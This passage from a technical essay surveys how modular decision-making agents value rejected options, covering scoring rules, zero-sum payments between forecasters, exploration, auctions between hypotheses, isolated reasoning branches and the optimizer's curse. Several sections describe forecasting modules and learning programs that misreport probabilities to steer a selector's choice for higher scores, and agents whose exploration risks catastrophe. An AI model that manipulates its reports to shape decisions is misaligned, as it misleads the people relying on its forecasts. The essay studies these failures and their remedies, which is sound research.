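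Both the random choice and the division are necessary. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. The table shows what the expert expects to earn under the quadratic score by reporting honestly, or by correcting A and lowering B to 69%.

| How the manager hires | Payment | Honest report | B lowered to 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
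| Always the higher price | Score | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 90% / 10% | Score | 0.0020 | 0.0156 |
| 90% / 10% | Score divided by probability | 0.0200 | −0.0042 |

With random hiring alone, lying is still far more profitable than honesty. The division reverses this, because the manager occasionally hires B despite the low price and the expert then pays a large penalty for the false forecast.

Chen and colleagues compare the rule to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will study for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

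They also prove that no payment rule works without the positive probabilities. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will certainly not choose, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ. Garrabrant found the same obstacle, which is that a score can't depend on something nobody observes.

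The rule has several drawbacks. The decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse, perhaps much worse. The largest possible payment also grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. A decision-maker with a fixed budget can therefore calculate the minimum probability for each option. If the undivided score for an option could cost at most $2 and the budget is $100, the option needs a probability of at least 2%, and the best option can have whatever probability remains. Rare but very large payments also make training noisy for modules that learn from their scores, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

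Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible, and if experts expect the manager to break it, they again have an incentive to lie. The researchers later suggested giving one expert a share of the profits and asking it to recommend an action, so that the decision-maker can follow the advice every time. But this works with only one expert, and it replaces the separate estimates with a single recommendation.

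Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random choices by having experts forecast the decision-maker's private signal about how good an option is, and scoring the forecasts against that signal instead of the result. In the hiring example, the manager could test both developers, keep the results secret, and pay the experts for predicting them. The manager then observes something about the rejected candidate too, and the experts' pay no longer depends on who gets the job, so the manager can always hire the better candidate. The method needs evidence about an option that doesn't come from taking it, and that evidence must be as independent of the experts' own information as the method assumes.

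### How people and learning programs respond

The proofs concern experts who calculate perfectly. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and showed them the contents of two urns, each holding either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. Participants traded in a market on each urn, and a computer then used the prices to choose an urn and draw a ball from it. The goal was to draw a black ball. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a test on the rules, and displayed each market's expected payout on the screen.

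People who traded alone manipulated prices when they could profit from it, but only a little, even though manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average. The combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and almost 6 points larger when it always chose the urn with the higher price. The worse urn ended with the higher price 17.4% of the time in the first case and 21.8% in the second. When the researchers added a second trader, who could profit by correcting a false price, they found no manipulation.

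The experiment also included a rule that chose randomly but favored the urn with the higher price. Prices were no more accurate than under the deterministic rule, and the computer picked the worse urn 40.2% of the time instead of 21.8%. Teschner and colleagues conclude that random choice does more harm than the manipulation it is meant to prevent. However, their payments seem to have depended only on the color of the ball, without division by the probability of the choice. The second row of the hiring table suggests that traders should still manipulate in that case, so the result is weak evidence about decision scoring rules, though it does show how much random choice can worsen decisions.

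*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used learning programs instead of people, and did divide the scores. Each program drew a ball from one of two urns. The ball's color hinted at which urn was good, and the program then reported a probability for each urn. The decision-maker took the urn with the higher probability 90% of the time. The programs adjusted their reports by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes that increased the score. They learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities, although the decision-maker still lost something by taking the wrong urn 10% of the time.

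The researchers then switched to always taking the urn with the higher probability. With one program, the result depended on its random starting point. Most of the programs still learned to report accurately, although misreporting would have earned more. Some learned the trick from the hiring example. When they drew a ball that was good news about one urn, they lowered their report for the other, even though they had learned nothing about it.

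None of the programs learned to lie this way after bad news, although it would have raised their scores then too. To change the decision, a program would have had to lower the other urn's probability much further, and a lie too small to change the decision only reduces the score. A training method that improves by small steps therefore has trouble reaching a lie large enough to work. The reports were accurate partly because the training method was weak, and a program that could plan a large lie might be less accurate.

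When three programs reported in turn, the first exaggerated both probabilities and the other two corrected its reports. The final reports were about as accurate as when the option was chosen at random, but the first program received much more than its share of the reward.

### Paying modules for beating each other

In both experiments, competition limited the damage. Hudson turns this into a method that needs at least two modules forecasting the same options. After the selector takes an option, each module receives its score for that option minus the average score of the other modules, so the payments add up to zero.

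This removes the incentive to steer the selector toward predictable options, because an easier option raises every module's score equally. A module can outscore the others only by predicting the chosen option more accurately.

The selector also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it is optimistic, meaning it uses only the most favorable forecast for each option and picks the option with the best one. Suppose two modules both have the information that developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance.

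- If both claim that B's chance is 60%, the selector hires A and both modules get zero. Either one can switch to the true 80%. The selector then hires B, and under the quadratic score the honest module expects to gain 0.08 from the other.
- If both claim that A's chance is 90%, the selector hires A. Either one can switch to the true 70%. The other module's forecast still gets A hired, and the honest module again expects to gain 0.08.

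Neither lie is stable. In an equilibrium, no module can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the selector takes the best option and all the modules report honestly on it. The selector never has to choose at random.

The modules can still be wrong about A, because nobody scores those forecasts, but only within limits. If one module forecast a 10% chance for A, the other could forecast slightly more than 80%, get A hired, and win because its error was much smaller. By the same arithmetic, a false forecast for A can survive only if it lies between 60% and 80%. Such a forecast does no harm, since the selector hires B either way.

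Another version of the selector makes modules strictly prefer honesty about every option. If the modules disagree about any options, the selector takes one of those, and otherwise it takes the best option. When both modules tell the same lie about A, either can win the comparison by reporting the truth, because the disagreement makes the selector hire A. The only equilibrium is for both to be honest about both developers, and the selector then hires B. The threat to hire A keeps the modules honest, and the selector never carries it out, as with the chicken rule.

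The threat works only if the modules' estimates match exactly. If one estimate is 70.1% and the other is 70.2%, the selector has to take an option on which the estimates differ, however bad it is. Hudson acknowledges that with slight errors or noise, this selector's choices would be unrelated to the decision-maker's preferences. The optimistic selector is much less affected by small errors.

One compromise is for the selector to randomize only among options that the decision-maker would be willing to take. This gives the modules a strict incentive to report honestly on those options. Decision scoring rules, in contrast, require a positive probability for every option, including disastrous ones.

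Hudson also proves that, among payment rules that treat all outcomes alike and don't build in the decision-maker's preferences, only zero-sum rules achieve this. A designer therefore can't expect ordinary training for accuracy to produce the same incentives.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks whose forecasts influenced the decision. Under ordinary training, their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kept improving. It also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. But the simulated decision-maker chose at random, favoring better-looking actions, so even actions it was unlikely to choose were sometimes taken and their outcomes observed. The simulation supports the claim that zero-sum payments discourage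 manipulation, but it doesn't test whether they work when the decision-maker never tries the worse-looking actions.

The proofs assume that the modules reach an equilibrium and that they all have the true probabilities for every option. The assumption about true probabilities matters most for modules that learn. If one module had the correct value of 1 for the $10, it could report 1. The optimistic selector would then take the $10, and the module would gain at the expense of any rival that had reported 0. Garrabrant's dominant trader could not stay dominant under these rules, because its wealth would no longer let it outvote the others. But suppose two modules learn about option X from the same record, in which X was tried once and yielded nothing. Both sincerely report the same low value for X, and neither expects to gain by changing its report. The selector takes Y every time, just as it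 would with one module.

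## Trying rejected options: exploration and auctions

If all the modules have learned from the same unlucky trial of an option, no payment rule can correct their estimates. The agent has to take the option again. Agents usually do this through exploration, taking each option with some small probability ε regardless of its estimated value.

Garrabrant gave his market-based agent an exploration step for the two bills:

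1. If the market gives the $5 a probability below ε, take the $5.
2. If the market gives the $10 a probability below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected utility.

An agent that is too sure of one action therefore takes the other, so this is a version of the chicken rule for probabilities. It fixes the five-and-ten problem. Suppose ε is 1% and a dominant trader holds the estimate for the $10 near 0. The market's probability that the agent takes the $10 cannot stay below 1% for long, because the agent would then take it and anyone who had bet on that would profit. So the agent takes the $10 about once in a hundred rounds. In those rounds the contracts on the $10 pay out, and the trader loses money. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the estimate down, and the agent takes the $10 in all but about 1% of rounds.

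### Why the agent must not foresee its exploration

If the agent instead explored on a fixed schedule, taking the $10 in every hundredth round, a trader could value the $10 at 1 in those rounds and at 0 in the rest. The trader would lose nothing, because its bets on the $10 would be right whenever they counted, and the agent would take the $5 in 99 rounds out of 100.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat this as a separate case where the results of exploration don't apply. Similarly, if the modules of a proof-based agent can prove that it won't explore this time, they can again reason from what the selector will do, and the Löbian argument returns. The rule about being too sure prevents both failures, because the agent does the opposite of any confident prediction.

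Even unpredictable exploration gives rough estimates at first. *Musings on Exploration* points out that a conditional expectation is one number divided by the probability of the action, so a small probability magnifies any error in that number. With ε at 1%, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1.

### Dangerous options

An exploring agent takes options that look terrible, including some that really are terrible. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or assign optimistic values to untried ones, so they don't steer the agent away from actions that could destroy or trap it, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that nobody should try just to gain information, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

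Exploring less often only delays the damage. An agent that explores with probability 1/*n* in round *n* has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting from round 2 to round 1,000 without exploring. If it never stops exploring, it will eventually try every option that stays available. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that, in sufficiently difficult environments, any agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The paper proposes an agent with a weaker guarantee, whose exploration another agent oversees, and compares this to parents letting children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

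*Musings on Exploration* proposes that the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by trying, and when it doesn't expect a trap. But an agent that starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to disaster will never depart from that routine and never find out that it was wrong, which is the original problem in another form. The post acknowledges this and suggests that the agent defer to a human whenever it suspects a trap.

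One reader replied that most exploration need not happen in the agent's own lifetime, because a large agent could simulate a slightly smaller one choosing between the two bills and learn from the outcome. The post's author answered that the standard design still explores infinitely often, regardless of where it gets its information.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves some of its uncertainty without probabilities and ranks its policies by their worst result in any world it considers possible. One option in the experiment gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first option also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000.

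When 99% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. An ordinary Bayesian agent that assigned a 1% probability to a risky world had a rate of 65%, but one that assigned the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. Choosing the worse option in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss was equivalent to choosing it 99 times, and the Bayesian agent's to choosing it once.

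### What a random trial leaves out

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A random theft might benefit the agent, since the interviewer may not be able to predict it, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. An agent that stole routinely would look untrustworthy and wouldn't get the job. If the agent learned about stealing from its random thefts, it would therefore misjudge the effects of stealing routinely.

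Garrabrant built a version of the two-bill problem in which this ruins the agent. Its utility is now

(*A* + 100 × *P*) / 1000

where *A* is the amount it takes and *P* is the probability that its own market assigned to its taking the $5. The agent gets a little for taking the $10 and much more for being expected to take the $5.

| | Market expects the $5 | Market expects the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
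| Agent takes the $10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

Suppose the agent starts by reliably taking the $5, which earns it 0.105. Occasionally it explores by taking the $10, and the agent gets 0.110 because the market didn't predict this. It learns that the $10 is better and starts taking it regularly. The market then comes to expect the $10, and the agent's utility falls to 0.010. Switching back looks worse, because an exploratory $5 now earns only 0.005.

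These observations are all accurate. But an agent that takes the $5 with probability *p*, and whose market reflects this, earns 0.010 + 0.095*p* on average. Exploration has moved the agent from the best policy to the worst. It no longer takes the $5 reliably, so it gets no new evidence of what reliably taking it would earn.

A causal decision theorist could defend each choice, because the $10 is worth 0.005 more in both columns. A designer who cared about the total would still prefer an agent that kept taking the $5.

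*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. If the agent can foresee it too, the bad counterfactuals return. The post therefore splits the decision into two stages. The agent first runs its market briefly and uses it to choose a policy, with some exploration. It then runs the market for longer and lets the policy determine the action.

The early market can't predict the exploration, but a predictor that has computed for longer can. In Garrabrant's problem, such a predictor would expect the $5 whenever the early stage had settled on it, so the agent would see 0.105 for the $5 and 0.010 for the $10. The drawback is that a less informed stage makes the important choice. The post looks for the earliest stage that can choose sensibly, but doesn't define "sensibly".

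### Ratifiable policies

The agent's fall from 0.105 to 0.010 is an instance of a general result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A value-based program estimates what each action is worth and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such programs in problems where rewards depend on both the program's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action.

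A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In Garrabrant's problem, the $10 is worth more than the $5 whatever the market expects, so neither always taking the $5 nor any mixture of the two is ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is always taking the $10, under which the $5 would earn only 0.005. This policy has the lowest average utility.

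Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based program settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the program ends up almost always taking an action whose estimate is the highest, or very nearly so, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. This is because, if some other action were better under the final policy, accurate estimates would eventually show this and the program would switch.

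One practical example is a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks good. Once a company deploys many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. The cars then take much longer to arrive and lose some of the safety benefit of careful driving.

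With too little exploration, the theorem gives only the weaker condition that all the actions the program actually takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this. A program that stops exploring can therefore keep taking the $5 in Garrabrant's problem and earn 0.105, but it can also keep taking the $5 in the original problem, where the $10 is better. Exploration helps the agent in the original problem and hurts it in Garrabrant's, although the agent's observations about the $10 look much the same in both.

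Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities a traveler will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to pick each city with equal probability. But a program that picks the action with the highest estimate, except for rare exploration, never mixes evenly, so it cannot settle on any policy.

### Evaluating policies instead of actions

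One solution is to estimate the value of each policy. In Garrabrant's problem, a module for "always take the $5" would return 0.105 and a module for "always take the $10" would return 0.010, so a selector that compared policies would make the better choice.

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box held 1, and an opaque box held 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent searched a grid of policies, calculated how the predictor would respond to each, and chose the best. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking one box is worth 10*a* on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10*a*, so taking one is better when *a* is above 0.55. The agent switched between one box and two at this value. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

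The researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that comparing policies gives the right answer when the agent knows how its surroundings respond to each policy, which is the knowledge exploration was supposed to supply.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) addresses the learning problem for policies that change the environment in which they operate. Most work on performative reinforcement learning looks for a stable policy, meaning one that is best in the environment it produces. In a one-step problem, a stable policy is the same as a ratifiable one. Chen and Huang point out that a stable policy can be much worse than the policy that is best overall.

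Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures the total reward of each, and moves in the direction that increases the reward. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent that raised its probability of taking the $5 from 50% to 51% would see its average utility rise from 0.0575 to 0.05845, and would keep raising the probability. This works only if the market has time to respond to each new policy. The proof also requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy, and the objective to include a term that rewards randomness strongly enough to outweigh the environment's response.

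Stability is still a common goal. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that draw a policy at random for each episode, because a single stable policy may not exist if the environment responds abruptly. The stability test compares the agent with every alternative policy, but an alternative "does not receive its own performative effect". In Garrabrant's problem, the test would score "always take the $5" at 0.005 in rounds where the market predicted the $10, so the agent that earns 0.010 would pass.

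### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimating rejected options at all. Their theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes. The agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and learns which hypotheses to follow. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent also announces an estimate of the reward it is about to get. They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two criteria:

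- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

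Neither criterion is much use alone. An agent that always estimated 0 would avoid overestimation but could still choose badly. Coverage prevents this, because a hypothesis with a slightly higher estimate would have to win if its choices earned that much.

The researchers show that an auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the smaller of its wealth and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. In their example, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, an amount that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

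As in Garrabrant's original example, the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Hypothesis 1 recommends the $5 and promises 0.5. Hypothesis 2 recommends the $10 and promises 1. The first tie goes to the $5.

| Round | Bid for the $5 | Bid for the $10 | Bill taken | Reward | Hypothesis 2's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
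| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | $5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | $10 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $10 | 1 | 1.09 |

For four rounds, hypothesis 2 has too little money to win the auction. In round 5, its allowance lets it bid slightly more than 0.5. It pays 0.52, receives 1, and can afford to bid its full promise from then on. The agent takes the $10 in every later round.

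A hypothesis in this auction can't bet against an option, as the trader did when it held down the price of the $10 with void bets. It can only bid for a different option, and it has to pay if it wins. To keep the agent away from the $10 permanently, a hypothesis would have to promise more than 0.5 for the $5. If it started with a wealth of 100 and promised 1, it would lose 0.5 each time it won, and after a little over 200 rounds it could no longer afford to outbid the $10.

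Bad luck doesn't permanently rule out a good option either, though it can with a greedy selector. If option X gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, a hypothesis that recommends X and promises 0.59 may lose its wealth in a bad run, but its allowance eventually lets it bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when one option has random rewards with a mean that a hypothesis can calculate, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that mean.

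The agent needs the promises because without them it would have to compare its hypotheses by average reward, which depends on when it tested them. Suppose poor rounds offer 0.1 or 0.2 and rich rounds offer 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, their averages are 0.2 and 0.6, and the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis would promise 0.9 in the rich rounds, and the agent would have to test it there.

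### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues use the Simplified Adversarial Offer problem to show why they don't assign values to rejected options. Option *a*₀ always gives a reward of 0.5. Option *a*₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent's modules returned the true value of both options. If the agent were going to choose *a*₀, the module for *a*₁ would return 1 and the selector would choose *a*₁ instead. If the agent were going to choose *a*₁, that module would return 0 and the selector would choose *a*₀. So in this case, no deterministic agent can both have accurate modules and follow them.

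The auction agent does not need to know what reward *a*₁ would have given. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends *a*₀ and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends *a*₁ and promises 1. The first four rounds go as in the table. In round 5, hypothesis 2 wins with a bid of 0.52, but this time the reward is 0, and hypothesis 2 loses everything except its new allowance. The reward from following hypothesis 1 always matches its promise, so the agent can reject it only a limited number of times. In the long run, the agent takes *a*₀ in almost every round and gets 0.5 each time it does.

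The agent does badly when measured by regret, the standard used in much of the literature on bandit problems. Regret is the difference between the reward a learner received and the reward the best option would have given. An agent that takes *a*₀ has a regret of 0.5 in every round. It could reduce this by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomness.

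They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret is harmful. The first option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

On the standard Newcomb's problem, the auction agent learns to take one box. The proof uses a general guarantee. If some option yields at least a known amount whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can identify that option, the agent's long-run average is at least that amount. In Garrabrant's problem, the guarantee applies if the predictor can work out the result of each auction. Such a predictor predicts the $5 exactly when the agent takes it, so taking the $5 yields 0.105 every time, even in a test. A predictor that tracked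 only how often the agent had taken each bill would not predict a test of the $10. The test would yield 0.110, and the agent would drift toward the $10 as the exploring agent did.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent must use more computing time than its hypotheses are allowed. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend something else, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the coverage criterion. So the auction agent's choices must also be unpredictable to its own hypotheses, but they don't need to be random.

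### How long it takes and what it risks

These guarantees concern long-run behavior, which can take a very large number of rounds to appear. With the example allowance, the time before a poor hypothesis can outbid 0.5 depends on its place in the list. The second hypothesis wins in round 5 and the third in round 52. The fifth needs about 150,000 rounds, and the tenth about 3 × 10²¹.

A designer can give the hypotheses a larger allowance. If hypothesis *i* gets 1/(√*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, the tenth hypothesis can outbid 0.5 after about 660 rounds. The larger allowance makes the agent's estimates less accurate, because its total overestimation can be as large as the total allowance. Over the first 1,000 rounds, this limit averages about 0.012 per round with the original allowance and about 0.10 with the larger one.

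The agent also never stops testing bad options. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, hypothesis 2 loses its wealth in round 5, and its wealth then grows slowly until it can bid again. The agent tests it again in round 34, around round 250 and around round 1,800, with each gap about seven times as long as the one before. These tests lose little reward when the bad option yields 0. If the option destroys the agent, the agent does not survive the test in round 5. The auction needs less exploration than a fixed ε, but its first test of an option is no safer.

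The theory also counts only the reward for the current decision, so an option that gives a high reward now but ruins every later round looks good to the agent. Extending the auction to longer plans is difficult because a hypothesis has to own a plan while the agent carries it out. Suppose a plan ends with a reward of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a coin toss halfway through, so it is worth 0.5 on average. If rivals can buy the plan at any time for slightly more than the original bid, they will do so only after a good toss. The first bidder then gets its money back after a good toss and receives 0.1 after a bad one, so it loses money on any bid above 0.1. If rivals cannot buy the plan, a hypothesis that wins early can hold on to a mediocre plan until it ends, while better hypotheses wait.

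## Comparing estimates from branches that cannot see each other

An auction takes many rounds to identify good options, so an agent that decides only once has to compare estimates instead. A language model can produce these estimates by running parallel lines of reasoning, called branches, one for each option. In the simplest design, no branch can read what the others write.

*Visual Para-Thinker* (2026), which describes a model that reasons about images in parallel, defines this isolation strictly. A branch's internal states and output must stay the same whatever the other branches contain, and even if the other branches don't exist. A language model produces each word from earlier text, so designers can isolate a branch with a mask that hides the other branches' text from it. *Parallel-R1* (2025) compares models with and without such a mask, and warns that without it, information can leak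 between branches. Designers can also isolate branches by sending each question to the model in a separate call.

An isolated branch's text contains neither the other branches' verdicts nor any sign of the coming choice. A branch that evaluates taking the $10 cannot read that the selector is likely to pick the $5, so it isn't given the premise that the agent will refuse the $10. It may still guess the other branches' verdicts, because the branches usually run on the same model. It could work out what it would conclude in their place, much as the $10 module worked out the $5 module's answer from that module's code.

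Isolation also makes errors more independent, which helps when several branches answer the same question and vote. If three independent branches are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Asking one branch three times doesn't have this effect. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that successive answers from a single line of reasoning share most of their history, so they tend to be wrong together.

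Branches of one model also share their training, so they make some of the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if the errors of *n* voters have correlation γ, their vote is only as stable as one among *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a vote among a thousand branches is about as stable as one among ten independent voters.

### One budget and two plans

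The main drawback of isolation is that each branch has to make its own assumptions about anything its question doesn't specify. Suppose a bakery has $100,000 to invest. In spring it can buy an oven or a van, at $30,000 each. In autumn it can spend $70,000 on staff, either bakers for the oven or drivers for the van. The oven brings a profit of $20,000 by itself and $80,000 with bakers. The van brings $50,000 by itself and $90,000 with drivers.

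One branch evaluates the oven and another the van. Neither question mentions the autumn, so each branch assumes that its plan can use the whole budget and that the bakery will hire the staff the plan needs. The branches return $80,000 and $90,000.

Both estimates may be accurate, but one assumes that the autumn money pays bakers and the other that it pays drivers. Comparing them does no harm if the bakery picks one plan and completes it. But a selector that started every promising plan would buy both the oven and the van, leaving $40,000, which is too little to pay either the bakers or the drivers. The two estimates add up to $170,000, but the bakery would make $70,000, less than either plan would have made alone.

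Two isolated branches may also fill in the same missing information differently, and neither can detect the mismatch. The table shows what the selector does in each case.

| Oven branch assumes | Van branch assumes | Estimates (oven, van) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers follow | Drivers follow | $80,000, $90,000 | Van |
| Bakers follow | No drivers follow | $80,000, $50,000 | Oven |
| No bakers follow | Drivers follow | $20,000, $90,000 | Van |
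| No bakers follow | No drivers follow | $20,000, $50,000 | Van |

The bakery loses $10,000 when only the van branch is pessimistic. It buys the oven, and because it has no van, it hires no drivers. The van branch's assumption therefore comes true, even though hiring drivers would have been the best choice if the bakery had owned a van. This makes the $50,000 a spurious counterfactual.

The oven branch's optimistic assumption comes true in the same way. Once the bakery owns an oven, bakers add $60,000 to its profit and drivers add nothing, so it hires bakers. The $80,000 estimate caused the purchase, and the purchase caused the hiring on which the estimate was based. Anyone who checked afterwards would find that the estimate was right about both the profit and the bakery's behavior.

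A designer can prevent the mismatch by including the budget and the autumn decision in both questions. The usual method is to work backward, first finding the best autumn step after each purchase and then valuing each purchase on the assumption that the bakery will take that step. This gives values of $80,000 and $90,000. The method relies on the bakery taking the best step when autumn comes, which an agent like Professor Procrastinate would not do.

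### Work that passes alone and fails together

Teams of coding agents provide the clearest evidence of mismatched assumptions. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents that change a program for looking up prices. One adds a cache, which stores recent prices so that the program queries the database less often, and makes the existing update function clear it. The other agent cannot see this change and adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. Each change works by itself, but after the merge the program still reports a price of 100 when the database has changed to 80, because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

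To test this systematically, the researchers changed how other code has to call 12 functions in Django, a widely used web framework. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old versions. In 105 of 108 runs, each change passed the tests on its own, but the combined changes failed some of them. When the model first received a short, accurate message about the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

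These rates don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the changes to conflict. When they ran agents on 417 pairs of real changes that Django's developers had already reviewed, only one run in 834 had such a failure. The developers may have removed conflicts during review.

Messages that agents write for themselves seem to help less than the researchers' message did. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) analyzes failed runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 58% of the parallel failures on tasks the paper classifies as contradictory, each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, for example because each left the merging to the other.

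The bakery that buys both the oven and the van also resembles the main agent described in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026). That agent starts too many helpers, or gives them too much to do, and then has too little time or too few resources for the critical work.

All three studies show inconsistency between pieces of work, but not self-fulfilling estimates. The agents were writing code rather than valuing options, and joint tests exposed the conflicts.

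### Why the winning estimate is too high

Even when branches make identical assumptions, random errors in their estimates tend to make the winning estimate too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. This selection error occurs because the selector picks the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

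Suppose two options have the same true value, and each branch's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger error equals the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The average has mean 0, and the gap has mean 2/√π, or about 1.13. The higher estimate is therefore too high by 1/√π, or about 0.56, on average, even though neither branch is biased.

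The excess grows slowly with the number of options, to about 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses an upper bound of √(2 ln *n*) for *n* options, which is about 3.7 for a thousand. If ten plans are each worth $80,000 and the estimates are typically off by $10,000, the winning plan will appear to be worth about $95,000.

Real differences between the options reduce the error, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If true values vary with standard deviation *s* and independent errors with standard deviation *e*, the winner's estimate is too high on average by

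κ × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where κ is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten, and so on. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the excess for ten options falls from 1.54 to about 1.09.

Only errors that differ between options matter here, because an error that raises every estimate equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Isolating the branches makes their errors more independent, which helps when they vote on one question, since the errors tend to cancel. But when each branch values a different option, independent errors make the selector more likely to choose an option because its value was overestimated.

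Selection error is easier to detect than a spurious underestimate, because the agent takes the overvalued option and sees the result. If its chosen plans keep earning $80,000 after estimates of about $95,000, the designer can subtract the $15,000 shortfall from future winning estimates. If a branch values a $100,000 plan at $60,000, the agent rejects the plan, and its record contains no evidence of the error.

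Correcting the winner's estimate doesn't necessarily improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* treats the two as separate goals that call for different methods. For example, if all the estimates are equally noisy, moving each one the same fraction of the way toward their average makes the winner's estimate more realistic but leaves the same option in first place.

### When nobody checks the winner again

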